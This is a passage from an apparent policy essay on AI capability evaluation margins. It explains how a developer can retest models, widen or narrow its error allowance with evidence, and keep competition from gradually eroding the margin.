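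The reply is persuasive about careless companies but less so about careful ones, which might lower their margins to the minimum once there is one. Publishing achieved margins would help, because customers and insurers could see which companies exceed the minimum. A regulator could also require any company that drops a stricter level to explain why before the change takes effect.

### Revising the margin without letting it drift

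A developer can learn whether its allowances for error are large enough by retesting old models with the best current methods. Without a fixed schedule, it will learn of errors only in the models that outsiders happened to study, and the others will seem to have had none. If it retests every model a year after the original test, it can check whether each new result falls within the original allowance.

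In the example, the combined factor of 2.23 should cover the error in 19 cases out of 20. Suppose one of the developer's last five models proved to be 2.5 times as capable as its original score. If the allowance is correct, the chance of at least one such miss in five models is 23%, so this could be bad luck. The chance of two misses is only about 2%, so a second would be strong evidence that the allowance was too small. Because a missed crossing is worse than a false alarm, the developer should widen the factor to 2.5 after the first miss and look for the cause. That lowers the alert level from 10.7 hours to 9.5, and the 8-hour model still passes.

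Narrowing the margin requires much more evidence. To show with 95% confidence that its allowance fails less than 5% of the time, a developer would need 59 models in a row without a miss, far more than any developer is likely to have on record.

A developer can justify a smaller margin by improving its test. If more and better tasks reduced the allowance for test error from 2 to 1.5, the required factor would fall to about 3.0 and the alert level would rise to 13.4 hours. Engineers used the same reasoning to lower the safety factor for pressure vessels as inspection improved.

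Competition can reduce margins without any such improvement. If five successive reviews each cut the required factor by 10% because a rival had a smaller one, the factor would fall from 3.75 to 2.2, and the alert level would rise from 10.7 hours to 18. Each cut would look small compared with the previous version. To prevent this, the developer can compare every revision with the first rule it published, just as a fixed baseline shows the total of many small increases in harm.

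A developer can also restrict how it changes its margin rule. It should reduce its allowance for an error only with new measurements and an outside evaluator's agreement, because a rival's margin should not count as evidence about the size of that error. A looser rule should apply only to models that the developer has not yet tested. In at least the next report, the developer can publish the verdict under both the old and new rules, so that readers can see whether the model passed only because the rule changed.
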